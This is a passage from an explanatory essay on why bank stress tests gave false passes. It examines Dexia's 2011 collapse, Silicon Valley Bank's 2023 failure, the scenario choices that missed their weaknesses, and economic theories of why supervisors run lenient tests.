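CEBS had tested government bonds in 2010 by assuming their prices fell, but only for bonds in the trading book. At the end of 2010 Dexia owned €22.0 billion of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government bonds, according to Whitbeck, but only €21 million of them were in the trading book. A price shock limited to the trading book would have affected about a thousandth of the bonds that worried investors.

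The Cour des comptes described this as a bias that the supervisors had knowingly accepted. It also found that the results made Dexia, the governments and the European Commission more confident that the bank could bear the risk. Dexia admitted to the court's investigators that it had been too optimistic about government debt in the 2010 test and had concluded from that test that it did not need more capital.

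The European Banking Authority closed part of this gap in 2011 by making banks set money aside for government bonds in the banking book too. The amount depended on the government's credit rating. For a bond with the lowest rating short of default, the authority assumed a 36.15% probability of default and a loss of 40% if default occurred:

0.3615 × 0.40 ≈ 0.145

The bank therefore had to set aside about 15% of the bond's value. This provision allowed for the possibility of default, although no government defaulted in the scenario. The authority wrote that its approach was consistent with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. Across all 90 banks, these provisions came to €11.5 billion, 3% of the total provisions for all lending.

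At a rate of 14.5%, Dexia would have set aside about €0.5 billion against the €3.4 billion of Greek bonds in its banking book. Six days after the stress test results came out, the association negotiating for Greece's private lenders agreed to write down the debt by 21%. Dexia eventually took a charge of €3.4 billion on Greek government bonds for 2011, including its insurance business.

Dexia would have passed even if supervisors had included a Greek default in the test. A €3.4 billion loss is only 2.4% of Dexia's risk-weighted assets, so including all of it on top of the scenario's other losses would have lowered the bank's final ratio from 10.4% to about 8%. Bringing the ratio down from 10.4% to 5% would have taken an extra loss of about €7.6 billion, equal to a third of everything Dexia had lent to the five governments. Leaving out a default still made Dexia's result look better, and it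 was a bad assumption for a test held during a government debt crisis.

### The cash that the ratio left out

A bank that lends for 20 years at a fixed rate and borrows for three months at a time loses money if short-term rates rise. It can protect itself with an interest rate swap, a contract in which it pays another bank a fixed rate and receives a variable one.

Suppose a bank has lent 100 to a town at a fixed rate and hedged the loan with an interest-rate swap, and long-term rates then fall. The loan is now worth 110, because it pays more than new loans do, and the swap has become a liability of 10. These changes cancel out, so the bank's capital and capital ratio are unchanged. But the swap contract requires the bank to hand over 10 in cash at once as collateral, while the town goes on paying the same interest as before.

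Dexia had done this across its whole balance sheet. According to the Cour des comptes, its swaps had a nominal value of more than €1,000 billion in the summer of 2011, and each fall of a tenth of a percentage point in long-term rates required another €1.2 billion in collateral. By the start of October it had to post more than €46 billion, over four times the equity in its accounts.

The adverse scenario could hardly have revealed this, because it had interest rates rising. Dexia was hurt when German rates fell as frightened investors bought German bonds. Even if the scenario had included a fall in rates, the collateral would not have appeared in the result, because posting collateral is not a loss.

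The test left out short-term borrowing for a similar reason. The European Banking Authority raised the interest that banks had to pay in the scenario but kept their mix of funding the same as in 2010. So, as in the 2010 test, a bank could always borrow if it paid enough.

### From July to October

The rating agency Moody's put Dexia's ratings under review in March, and Standard & Poor's followed in May. Both left them at a favourable level in July, but the Cour des comptes found that the threat of a downgrade had been enough to make lenders nervous. Over the summer Dexia lost €22 billion of short-term unsecured borrowing, most of it from American lenders.

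From August, more than 70% of Dexia's short-term borrowing was secured, so it had to hand over bonds as security. It was using up its acceptable bonds while their prices fell and it had to post more cash against its swaps. The announcement of a second-quarter loss of almost €4 billion made its position worse, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December 2012 on State aid SA.33760* (2014).

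On 23 August Dexia turned to the ECB's overnight lending facility. Its daily cash needs reached €15–20 billion. In August and September the French and Belgian central banks lent it bonds that the ECB would accept as collateral, in exchange for bonds that the ECB would not accept. From the end of September the French treasury's debt agency lent Dexia money overnight without collateral.

Moody's put the ratings under review again on 3 October, and depositors then began to withdraw money. The Cour des comptes counted withdrawals of more than €4 billion from the Belgian and Luxembourg banks between 30 September and 7 October, or 5% of their deposits. The European Commission put them at several hundred million euros over roughly the same week. By either estimate, depositors were the last to withdraw and took out far less than the market lenders had.

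Trading in Dexia's shares stopped on 6 October, and the central banks provided emergency loans. Under the deal announced on 10 October, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and the three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group. Dexia lost €11.6 billion in 2011 and ended the year with equity of minus €0.3 billion. France and Belgium put in another €5.5 billion in 2012.

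### "The situation has worsened since"

The European Commission defended the test while the rescue was still under discussion. According to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011), a spokesperson argued on 5 October that government debt markets had deteriorated since July. Michel Barnier, the commissioner for financial regulation, had made the same point the day before and added that the problem was now more about liquidity than solvency.

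The markets had deteriorated. The fall in interest rates over the summer added at least €5 billion to the collateral Dexia had to post. The rating agencies were watching its funding closely, and they had not downgraded it in July either. Dexia had also been reducing its short-term borrowing faster than its restructuring plan required.

But the weakness already existed in July, and officials knew about it. Dexia's French subsidiary had to hold enough liquid assets to cover everything falling due within a month. According to the Cour des comptes, it fell below that requirement in June 2010, and its supervisor established in May 2011 that it was in breach again, although Dexia disputed how the rule treated collateral payments. Whitbeck cites letters from 2010 in which the French supervisor warned about the subsidiary's liquidity and its growing collateral payments. On 29 April 2011, the trustee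 monitoring Dexia for the Commission also reported that the bank had missed its stable funding target at the end of 2010.

A more basic problem with the Commission's reply is that a stress test is meant to show what happens to a bank if conditions get worse, so worsening conditions are a poor excuse for the result.

Barnier's point about liquidity is stronger, but it doesn't support the conclusion that Dexia was safe. If Dexia was solvent but short of cash, the ratio of 10.4% may have been a fair result for what the test measured, but it was useless as a guide to whether Dexia would survive the year. The shortage of cash also reduced Dexia's capital. Because it had run out of funding, Dexia sold its Belgian bank and a portfolio of American assets, which accounted for about €4.0 billion and €2.6 billion of its 2011 loss. The capital ratio had excluded these losses until the sales forced Dexia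 to recognise them.

Dexia was already unsafe when it was tested, so its result was a false pass. Unlike AIB's pass, Dexia's might have stood even if every number in it had been audited.

### The caveats

The European Banking Authority has a better defence than the Commission, because the summary of its report included a warning. It wrote that a worsening of the government debt crisis might reduce the value of banks' bonds and change investors' appetite for risk, which could put pressure on the cost and availability of funding. It called getting every bank above 5% "necessary but not sufficient". Further on, it added that these indirect effects might matter more than direct losses on government bonds. This closely describes what happened to Dexia over the next three months.

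These caveats show that the authority did not hide the problem, but they are a weaker defence of the result because they applied to the banking system in general and named no bank. The authority recommended extra action for banks with large holdings of risky government debt, but only if their ratio was "above but close to 5%". Dexia had one of the largest holdings, but its ratio was 10.4%, so the recommendation did not cover it. The authority had recognised that the ratio missed something important, yet still used it to decide which of these banks needed extra action.

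In its statement on Dexia, the National Bank of Belgium mentioned several limits of the test, including that it was not a forecast, but did not mention the risk to funding. It also wrote that the assumptions and method were "intended to restore confidence in the resilience of the banks tested".

### What outsiders could work out

The European Banking Authority published an unusual amount of data with the results so that investors could run their own scenarios. It listed each bank's holdings of government debt by country, maturity and accounting category, which let anyone who doubted the official assumptions about Greece or Italy replace them.

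An outsider could see from these data that Dexia was unusual. Its bonds from the five troubled governments came to about 130% of its Core Tier 1 capital. In a chart that the Cour des comptes later drew from the same data, Dexia had the highest ratio among nine large European banks. A reader with Dexia's annual report could also have found the unrealised losses and calculated the 1.9%.

The funding was much harder to see. The authority published the banks' sources of funding and when their borrowing fell due only for all 90 banks combined. The sheets for individual banks did not show how much each had borrowed short-term or how much collateral it owed. Some of this was public elsewhere. Whitbeck notes that Dexia's chief executive had told analysts in October 2010 how much collateral the bank would have to post for each fall in German rates. To see the danger, a reader had to combine that remark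 with the annual report and the stress test data, and then guess that rates would fall.

American lenders withdrew that summer, but the evidence suggests they did so because of the rating agencies and a change in US rules for money market funds. There is no sign that the new data prompted them. Dexia itself went on using the official measure. De Groen (2011) notes in *A closer look at Dexia* that a month before the rescue the bank was still citing capital ratios well above the legal minimum. His paper, which explained why those ratios were misleading, came out on 19 October, nine days after the governments announced the break-up.

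## How US tests left out rising interest rates before the 2023 failures

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, had never taken an official stress test, unlike AIB and Dexia, which each passed one before failing. California's banking regulator closed SVB on 10 March 2023, and the Federal Reserve had not been due to test it until 2024. People who discuss that spring's bank failures often obscure the fact that SVB never received a false pass.

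The same goes for Signature Bank and First Republic, the two large banks that failed soon afterwards. New York regulators closed Signature on 12 March, and Quartz pointed out at the time that neither it nor SVB was on the Federal Reserve's latest list of banks to test. First Republic failed on 1 May. Neither Signature nor First Republic had a holding company, so their main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. According to RegReport's *FDIC jumps on stress-test bandwagon, releasing scenarios for banks with $250 billion* (2022), the FDIC's scenarios for that year were for banks with more than $250 billion in assets, and both banks were smaller than that.

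US stress testing still failed, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenario left out rising interest rates and its rules did not subject SVB to the test. Either omission alone would have been enough to miss the bank's exposure to rising rates.

### How a $200 billion bank went untested

After the 2008 crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards, including stress tests, to banking groups with assets of $50 billion or more. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories. SVB later entered Category IV, which has the lightest requirements. Banks in that category take the Federal Reserve's stress test only in even-numbered years and no longer have to run their own, as SVB had done every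 year from 2014 to 2018. Quartz reported that SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had lobbied for a higher threshold.

Growing banks also got time to prepare. A bank that crossed $100 billion by the end of September had to comply with the stress test rules from January of the second calendar year after that. SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in 2021, so the rules applied to it from January 2023. But its tests fell in even-numbered years, so the first was due in 2024.

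A delay makes sense for a bank that grows slowly past a threshold, but SVB grew quickly. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank's assets rose from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $100 billion in 2020 and more than $200 billion in 2021.

Under the old rules, the Federal Reserve would have tested SVB every year from 2020. In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve concluded that the changes had created weaker rules for a bank like SVB. It also noted in a footnote that SVB had been filing the regulatory reports for the stress test since 2021, so officials were collecting the data for a test two years before SVB failed but were not running one.

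In a chapter of *SVB and Beyond*, a book by Acharya, Cecchetti and colleagues, Bruce Tuckman argues that supervisors' failures to detect and punish problems at SVB mattered far more than the rule changes. The scenario the Federal Reserve was using is another reason to doubt that earlier testing would have helped.

### A severe scenario in which rates fell

The Federal Reserve published its *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) that February, when inflation was high and a growing worry. In the severe scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, share prices fell by 55%, inflation dropped from more than 8% to about 1.25% within three quarters, and interest rates stayed low or fell.

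| Interest rate | End of 2021 | Severe scenario | Baseline scenario | End of 2022, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | About 0% | Near 0% throughout | 1.5% by early 2025 | 4.5% |
| Ten-year government bonds | About 1.5% | 0.75% for three quarters, then back to 1.5% by early 2025 | 2.5% by early 2025 | 3.9% |

(The short-term rates are for three-month government debt, except the last, which is the Federal Reserve's own policy rate.)

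The baseline scenario followed a survey of private forecasters, who expected rates to rise. It was therefore worse than the severe scenario for a bank that owned a lot of bonds. Neither scenario came close to what happened. The American Bankers Association's *2022 stress test results and emerging headwinds* (2022) observed that by the middle of the year, interest rates were far above their stress test values, while unemployment and market volatility were far below theirs.

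The tests had rates fall because in the usual deep recession people spend less, inflation drops and the central bank cuts rates to revive the economy. This is roughly what happened in 2008 and 2020, and the Federal Reserve had built its severe scenarios around this pattern for years. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2022* (2022) lists the peak unemployment rate in each test since 2018. It was exactly 10% in four of the six tests and a little higher in the two that took place during the pandemic. In all six, short-term rates fell or stayed near zero.

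The Federal Reserve used to run a second, milder scenario alongside the severe one, and the milder scenario occasionally included rising rates, for example in 2014 and 2015. But the Fed cut the number of scenarios after the 2018 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, and dropped the milder one.

The Federal Reserve's design rules called for a larger downturn when the economy was strong. This avoided the mistake CEBS made in 2010, when the European scenario got easier as the forecast improved. But a larger downturn usually comes with a larger fall in interest rates, and long-term rates did fall further in the 2022 scenario than in the 2021 one. So making the test harsher for banks with risky loans could also make it easier on banks with long-dated bonds.

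The 2022 test did include one shock in which government bond yields rose. The Federal Reserve applied it only to banks with large trading operations, and only to their trading positions, private equity and certain other assets valued at market prices. CEBS had similarly limited its bond price shock to the trading book in 2010, which left out nearly all of Dexia's bonds.

Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor who had overseen its stress tests, said of the 2022 scenario that supervisors almost seemed to be "mailing it in" as monetary policy was turning dramatically (Anstey, *Summers, Tarullo Slam Stress Test Failures, Urge Deposit Clarity*). He added that including SVB in that test would have made little difference.

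An unchanging test had misled US officials before. Feldberg (2024) told a congressional subcommittee in *Stress Testing* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, took congressionally required stress tests from 2002 to 2008. The results showed strong capital until the companies failed. Their supervisor had never updated the model's estimates, although mortgage lending had changed greatly. Feldberg, who runs research at Yale's Program on Financial Stability and worked on the Federal Reserve's 2009 test, cited a study in which three Federal Reserve economists partly blamed the law. It required the supervisor to publish every detail of the model, which made changes cumbersome.

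### What rising rates do to a bond

A bond pays a fixed rate of interest. When rates rise, new bonds pay more, so buyers will only take an old one at a lower price. A bond's duration, measured in years, gives the approximate percentage fall in its price for each percentage point that rates rise. A portfolio worth 100 with a duration of 6 therefore loses about 18 when rates rise by three points:

100 × 6 × 0.03 = 18

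The formula is approximate. It slightly overstates the loss on an ordinary bond when rates rise a lot. It can understate the loss on mortgage-backed bonds, because homeowners with low-rate loans stop refinancing them and the bonds take longer to pay off.

The hypothetical bank introduced earlier had 400 of government bonds and 40 of capital. If the bonds had a duration of 6, a rise in interest rates of three percentage points would reduce their value by 72, almost twice the bank's capital. If the bank held them in its banking book, it would still report a capital ratio of 10%.

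Holding the bonds to maturity would not avoid the loss, because for years the bank would earn the old, low rate while its depositors could earn much more elsewhere. If depositors keep their money in accounts that pay nothing, the bank can lend it at the new, higher rates, and the extra income offsets some or all of the loss on the bonds. If they withdraw it, the bank has to sell the bonds at a loss.

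### Silicon Valley Bank's losses and deposits

US accounting rules divide most of a bank's bonds into two groups. Banks record "available-for-sale" bonds at market prices, although SVB, like other banks of its size, could leave the gains and losses out of its regulatory capital. Banks record "held-to-maturity" bonds at cost, but a bank that sells some of them early generally has to revalue all the rest.

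The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the April 2023 review, compares SVB at the end of 2022 with other US banks that had more than $100 billion in assets, excluding the very largest.

| | SVB | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other securities, share of total assets | 55% | 25% |
| Held-to-maturity, share of securities | 78% | 42% |
| Uninsured, share of deposits | 94% | 41% |
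| Capital ratio | 12% | 10% |

SVB looked stronger than its peers on the last line, which is the one that a US stress test starts from. (The ratio uses common equity Tier 1, the strictest of the US definitions of capital.)

SVB's held-to-maturity bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, close to the figure in the example. The Federal Reserve put the unrealised loss on its available-for-sale bonds at $2.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* cites an estimate that 85% of SVB's securities losses were on held-to-maturity bonds. If so, the $2.5 billion was the other 15%, and SVB's total loss was about $17 billion, including about $14 billion on held-to-maturity bonds.

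According to the Inspector General, the bank reported $15.5 billion of equity. That figure reflected the losses on its available-for-sale bonds but not those on its other bonds. Subtracting the remaining losses, $14 billion before tax, would have left roughly $1 billion to support $209 billion of assets.

Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. SVB's customers were mostly companies with far more than that in their accounts, so they had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85% of its deposits, by the Federal Reserve's estimate. By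 comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008.

The Congressional Research Service cites a study which found that one bank in ten had larger unrealised losses than SVB and one in ten had less capital, but only one in a hundred had a higher share of uninsured deposits. SVB was so fragile because it had both large losses and depositors who were likely to withdraw their money. Kitco's *Fed says banking sector looks set to weather recent turmoil* (2023) reported that the Federal Reserve likewise described SVB and Signature as "outliers" in their reliance on uninsured deposits. Signature and First Republic also had large unrealised losses.

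### Would a rising-rate scenario have failed the bank?

The policy rate rose by more than four percentage points in nine months, and at the end of that period SVB reported a capital ratio of 12.1%, against a requirement of 4.5% plus a 2.5% buffer. A stress test that had exactly predicted the path of rates and the bank's reported ratio would have passed SVB by a wide margin. A severe scenario would have added a recession and more bad loans, but loans were only 35% of the bank's assets.

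The main reason is that the losses on SVB's bonds did not count toward its capital ratio. Under the rules before 2019, SVB would have had to include the losses on its available-for-sale bonds. The Federal Reserve calculated that this would have lowered the ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still slightly above the average for its peers. The much larger losses on held-to-maturity bonds would have stayed out of the ratio under either set of rules.

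Higher rates also tend to raise a bank's income. Francisco Covas, head of research at the Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group funded by large banks, argued after the failure that a scenario with rising rates would not necessarily have required SVB to hold more capital, because extra interest income would have offset some of the fall in the value of its assets. Feldberg said that Covas "may have been talking his book, but he has a point", and noted that the International Monetary Fund had also doubted in 2020 that stress tests were the best tool for interest rate risk. Staff at the Federal Reserve also told its governors in February 2023 that margins were rising at most banks, according to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

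SVB differed from most banks. Its own models predicted that its interest income would rise with rates, but in late 2022 it fell. Customers were spending their cash quickly, and the bank had to replace deposits that paid no interest with expensive borrowing. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* recounts that the bank had also removed its hedges against rising rates because it was more worried about falling rates. In November 2022, its supervisors wrote that the bank's simulations were unreliable and, in the Inspector General's paraphrase, had given "a false sense of safety". A stress test with a good model of SVB's depositors might have caught the problem, but one that assumed they would behave like depositors elsewhere would probably have repeated the bank's mistake.

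The best evidence on the other side comes from a different test, the economic value of equity, used by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors. This measure is the present value of everything a bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes, so it revalues the bonds that the capital ratio leaves at cost. Under the committee's 2016 standard, supervisors should act if an interest rate shock would reduce this value by more than 15% of Tier 1 capital. US regulators never adopted the standard. SVB's annual reports, which Feldberg quotes, show that a rise of two percentage points would have cut its economic value by 22% in 2020 and by 35% in 2021. These are percentages of economic value rather than Tier 1 capital, so the comparison with 15% is slightly inexact, but the 2021 figure is more than double the limit. Feldberg has no doubt that both SVB and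 First Republic would have exceeded it.

Even this test has a weakness, because the result depends on how long the bank assumes its deposits will stay. SVB had been breaching its own limit for economic value on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to the latest breach by assuming that its deposits would last longer, which lowered the reported risk without changing the balance sheet.

None of these measures includes a run. A separate US rule requires the biggest banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. SVB was exempt, and the Federal Reserve estimates that by the end of February 2023 it would have fallen about $14 billion short of the full requirement. Under the reduced version that applies to some mid-sized banks, it would have passed with 102.5%. An extra $14 billion would have covered only about a third of the $40 billion withdrawn in a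 day, though Feldberg thinks a bank subject to the rule would probably have chosen different funding or different liquid assets from the start.

Supervisors would probably also have learned little from a test. In June 2022 an internal Federal Reserve report listed the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to their capital. SVB was on the list, and every bank ranked above it was smaller. In testimony to the Senate, Kupiec (2023) called the examiners' failure to appreciate these losses "shocking", because SVB disclosed them in its quarterly regulatory reports. Yet on the day it failed, SVB still had satisfactory official ratings for liquidity and for sensitivity to market risk. Investors were no quicker to see the problem, and only one of 24 analysts who followed SVB's shares in early March 2023 recommended selling.

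A bad stress test result might still have had an effect that the internal reports did not, because stress test results help determine how much capital a bank must have. The Federal Reserve also suggests that regular testing would have improved SVB's capital planning and drawn closer scrutiny. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure. But if the Federal Reserve had only added rising rates to its existing test, SVB would most likely have passed, and that would have been a false pass of the same kind as Dexia's. For SVB to fail, the test would also have had to count its bonds at market value or assume that depositors would withdraw their money.

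Covas (2024), speaking for banks with more than $100 billion of US assets, told the congressional subcommittee that Feldberg also addressed that the stress tests had "consistently demonstrated that U.S. banks are well capitalized". SVB was also well capitalised by the official ratio before it failed.

### What the Federal Reserve has changed

Shortly before SVB failed, the Federal Reserve added an "exploratory market shock" with inflation and rising interest rates to its 2023 stress test. Banking Dive reported that the shock applied only to the trading books of the eight largest banks and had no effect on their capital requirements. It would not have covered SVB's bonds, because SVB was not one of those banks and did not hold the bonds for trading.

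After the failure, the Federal Reserve suggested in its review that supervisors reconsider how to reflect interest rate risk in capital and try working backwards from a bank's collapse to its possible causes. That October, Barr (2023) argued for running several exploratory scenarios in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*. He pointed to SVB, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr calls for multiple exploratory scenarios in stress tests*. Acharya proposed a more specific stress test in *SVB and Beyond*, built around stagflation, in which the economy is weak while inflation stays high.

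The 2024 test came closest to filling the gap. Alongside the usual severe scenario, the Federal Reserve ran exploratory ones in which inflation and interest rates rose and banks suddenly had to pay much more to keep their deposits, a combination very close to what hurt SVB. *The American way*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, described the new scenario as an attempt to bridge the gap that SVB had exposed, and reported that bankers were divided over it. However, the Federal Reserve did not use the results to set capital requirements, and it published them for the banks as a group, which made it hard to spot a single outlier.

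The scenario that does set capital requirements still combined a recession with falling interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *2024 Stress Test Scenarios* (2024) describes a severe global recession in which unemployment rises by 6.3 percentage points. In the severe scenario in *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test (DFAST) Baseline and Severely Adverse Scenarios* (2025), three-month rates fall from 4.4% almost to zero. The exploratory analysis that year shifted to losses at hedge funds and other lenders outside the banking system. Rates fell again in the severe scenario of the 2026 test.

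There is a fair argument for testing banks against falling rates. Recessions with falling rates are still the most common kind, and when rates are well above zero, a fall squeezes what banks earn on their loans. But Tarullo (2024) thinks the stress tests as a whole have been diluted and become routine and predictable, and Feldberg agrees. A bank that knows roughly which scenario is coming can arrange its balance sheet to do well in it.

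The tests' coverage of banks has not changed much either. Many mid-sized banks still take the test only every second year, so the Federal Reserve tested 31 banks in 2024, 22 in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

Changes to the definition of capital may matter more than changes to the test scenario. CryptoSlate reported on a 2026 proposal that would make large regional banks count unrealised losses in their capital. Its value would depend on which bonds it covered. A rule limited to available-for-sale bonds would have left out about 85% of SVB's unrealised losses, and it would give banks a reason to classify more bonds as held-to-maturity.

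## Why supervisors make lenient tests

Supervisors often knew about the weaknesses their tests missed. They had told AIB to raise capital, warned Dexia about its collateral payments and listed SVB among the banks with large unrealised losses. So ignorance explains only part of the leniency. Economists and former officials have offered several other explanations, and each fits some of these cases better than others.

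### A government that cannot afford bad news

Announcing that a bank is weak may start a run that destroys it. A government with enough money can make the announcement and then guarantee the bank's deposits or put in capital. A government without that money has a reason to prefer a test that finds few weaknesses. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models this idea.

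Banks in the model are either strong or weak, and outsiders can't tell which. Depositors run on a bank if they think it is too likely to be weak. Lenders charge every bank an interest rate high enough to cover their losses on the weak ones. Strong banks refuse to borrow at that rate, so their good projects go unfunded. (Economists call hidden bad goods "lemons", after unreliable used cars.) The model assumes that it takes less doubt to freeze lending than to start a run, because credit markets usually freeze first.

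Suppose that 60 out of 100 banks are strong. Depositors stay with a bank as long as they think it has at least a 50% chance of being strong. Strong banks can borrow at an acceptable rate only if lenders think that at least 75% of the banks with the same grade are strong. Without a test, everyone gives every bank a 60% chance, so nobody runs but no strong bank borrows. The government can improve on this with either of two tests:

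| | Informative test | Cautious test |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with the good grade | 80 (60 strong, 20 weak) | 40 (30 strong, 10 weak) |
| Banks with the bad grade | 20 (all weak) | 60 (30 strong, 30 weak) |
| Strong banks that can borrow | 60 | 30 |
| Banks that suffer a run | 20 | 0 |

The informative test lets every strong bank borrow again but causes 20 runs. The cautious test causes no runs, because half the banks with the bad grade are strong, but it leaves 30 strong banks unable to borrow. If the government can guarantee deposits at the 20 banks that fail the informative test, it removes that test's main drawback. But guarantees cost money, and in the model the economic damage from raising that money grows with the square of the amount, and faster for a government with weak finances. A government with stronger finances will therefore choose the informative test in a wider range of conditions.

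A government with weak finances can even end up spending more than one with strong finances. It discloses little about its banks to avoid runs, so lending stays frozen and it has to subsidise credit. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues get this result from numerical examples in which a cautious government doesn't know beforehand how many banks are weak, so it isn't a general rule.

In the model, even the informative test passes 20 weak banks, because failing them too would cause more runs without helping any more strong banks to borrow. Depositors know how the test works and interpret each grade correctly, so the model can explain why a government would choose an uninformative test, but not why anyone would trust one too much.

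The model also assumes that governments can't secretly change the results. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues think governments would struggle to hide bad results, and that the surest way to keep information from the public is not to produce it. *Rollover risk and stress test credibility* drops this assumption and lets a supervisor bias the results, subject to a penalty. Misreporting can then prevent bank failures, but only if the supervisor is already credible enough.

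### The American test of 2009

The usual contrast with Europe is the first US test, which covered the 19 largest banking groups. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the groups would lose $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. Their loan losses would reach 9.1%, a higher rate than in any two-year period since 1920, including the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the 19 were short of capital, by $185 billion in total. Asset sales, restructured capital and better earnings since the end of 2008 had already reduced that to $75 billion. The ten had 30 days to write a plan for raising the rest and six months to carry it out.

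The government had the money ready. Four days after the results, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke said in a speech, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), that the Treasury had made a "firm commitment" to provide capital as a bridge until the banks could raise it privately. Officials had set up the test under the same programme that offered this capital, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The banks hardly needed it. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, recalls that nine of the ten found private money by the deadline, and he thinks the backstop played a big role in the test's success. In November, the Dallas Fed (2009) reported that the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity.

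The test was less harsh than its reputation, though. Bernanke said that its loss rates were near the middle of the range of private estimates, and that it did not address liquidity. Nearly all the banks would have met the standard that CEBS used a year later, a Tier 1 ratio of 6%. The Federal Reserve found "virtually no shortfall in overall Tier 1 capital". Almost all of the $185 billion came from a second requirement, that common equity, which absorbs losses first, should stay above 4% of risk-weighted assets. Without that requirement, US officials could have announced a reassuring result using the same scenario and loss estimates.

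The theory fits Ireland fairly well. The Irish government was losing investors' confidence when its banks passed the July 2010 stress test, and the demanding test of March 2011 came after the government had secured €85 billion. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues point to a similar change at the European level. In 2014, after the euro area had created a rescue fund and the ECB had offered to support government bond markets, the ECB reviewed banks' assets much more rigorously.

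Both examples have another possible explanation. Ireland's lenders had asked for the second test. The ECB was about to take over supervision of those banks and had no record with them to defend. The Irish authorities had also published some very bad news without a backstop, including how much capital AIB and Anglo needed.

Dexia is harder to explain this way, because France and Belgium were not short of money as Ireland was, and they were able to rescue Dexia within three months of the test. But they shared the test with much weaker governments. A common scenario that included a Greek or Italian default would have raised doubts about the governments that were supposed to rescue their own banks. The theory doesn't explain the Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario at all, because the United States had plenty of money and there was no banking crisis.

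### Marking one's own work

David Aikman, a former Bank of England official who runs the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London, offers an explanation that also applies in calm years. The authority that runs a stress test often supervises the banks too. If it finds that they lack capital, it exposes a failure by its own supervisors. In *Are stress tests still worth the stress?*, a 2026 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, he argues that this conflict of interest favours reassurance over finding problems. Officials also have a career incentive to reassure, since few people gain from presiding over a test that upsets markets.

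His main evidence is the Bank of England's 2021 test. At the start of the scenario, global growth fell by about seven standard deviations, a shock roughly the size of the 2020 collapse. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by five or six percentage points and their leverage ratios by about one, and no major bank missed its pass mark. Aikman finds this implausible, partly because markets in 2020 stabilised only after central banks intervened on a huge scale. He also cites SRISK, which uses share prices to estimate how much capital banks would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. By that measure, UK banks would have been £50–60 billion short.

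The Bank's language changed too. In 2016 it reported that the test had revealed some capital inadequacies at three banks. In 2021 it described the test as a "cross-check" on its own committee's judgement that the system was resilient. To Aikman, this looks like an exercise designed to confirm what officials had already concluded.

Finally, he compares supervisors with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which tests banks it does not supervise. In October 2020 the IMF found that about 30% of the world's most systemically important banks would end its scenario with a capital ratio below 8%.

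The conflict of interest is real, but this evidence doesn't isolate its effect. The language would also have become more confident if the banks had become stronger. SRISK uses share prices and a leverage ratio, and Dexia showed that a leverage ratio can differ greatly from a risk-weighted one even when the scenario is unbiased. The IMF tested a different group of banks under a different scenario, and a ratio below 8% is not necessarily a fail. A much better comparison would have a supervisor and an outsider test the same banks under the same scenario.

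At least some of the good results may also have an innocent explanation. *Paradoxical stress test results* (Berges and Morales, 2025) reports that US banks' combined capital ratio fell from 13.4% to 11.6% in the 2025 test. This was a smaller fall than in recent years, although the paper describes the scenario as harsher. It reports a similar pattern in Europe and attributes both results to higher profits and wider interest margins. That is plausible, provided the income projections were less generous than those in the 2010 European test.

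The 2009 test shows that a supervisor can report bad news about its own banks. The Federal Reserve supervised all 19 groups and still found ten of them short of capital. But the public already knew that American banks were in trouble, so admitting it did officials little harm. The pressure that Aikman describes should be strongest after several quiet years, when a bad result would come as a surprise.

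### Passing a bank to influence the next one

A supervisor may also think about how banks will react to a result. *Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (Shapiro and Zeng, 2020) models a regulator that tests the same bank twice. The bank doesn't know whether the regulator is a lenient type that passes every bank, a strict type that fails every bank, or a strategic type that weighs the costs and benefits. A bank that fails has to raise new capital, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller share. If it expects to fail the second test, it may avoid risky loans and buy safe assets instead.

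In the "soft" equilibrium, a strategic regulator wants more lending, so it sometimes passes a bank whose loans are bad. The bank then thinks the regulator is probably lenient and keeps lending. In the "tough" equilibrium, the regulator worries more about excessive risk and sometimes fails a bank whose loans are good. Between these two cases, the regulator does best by reporting what it finds.

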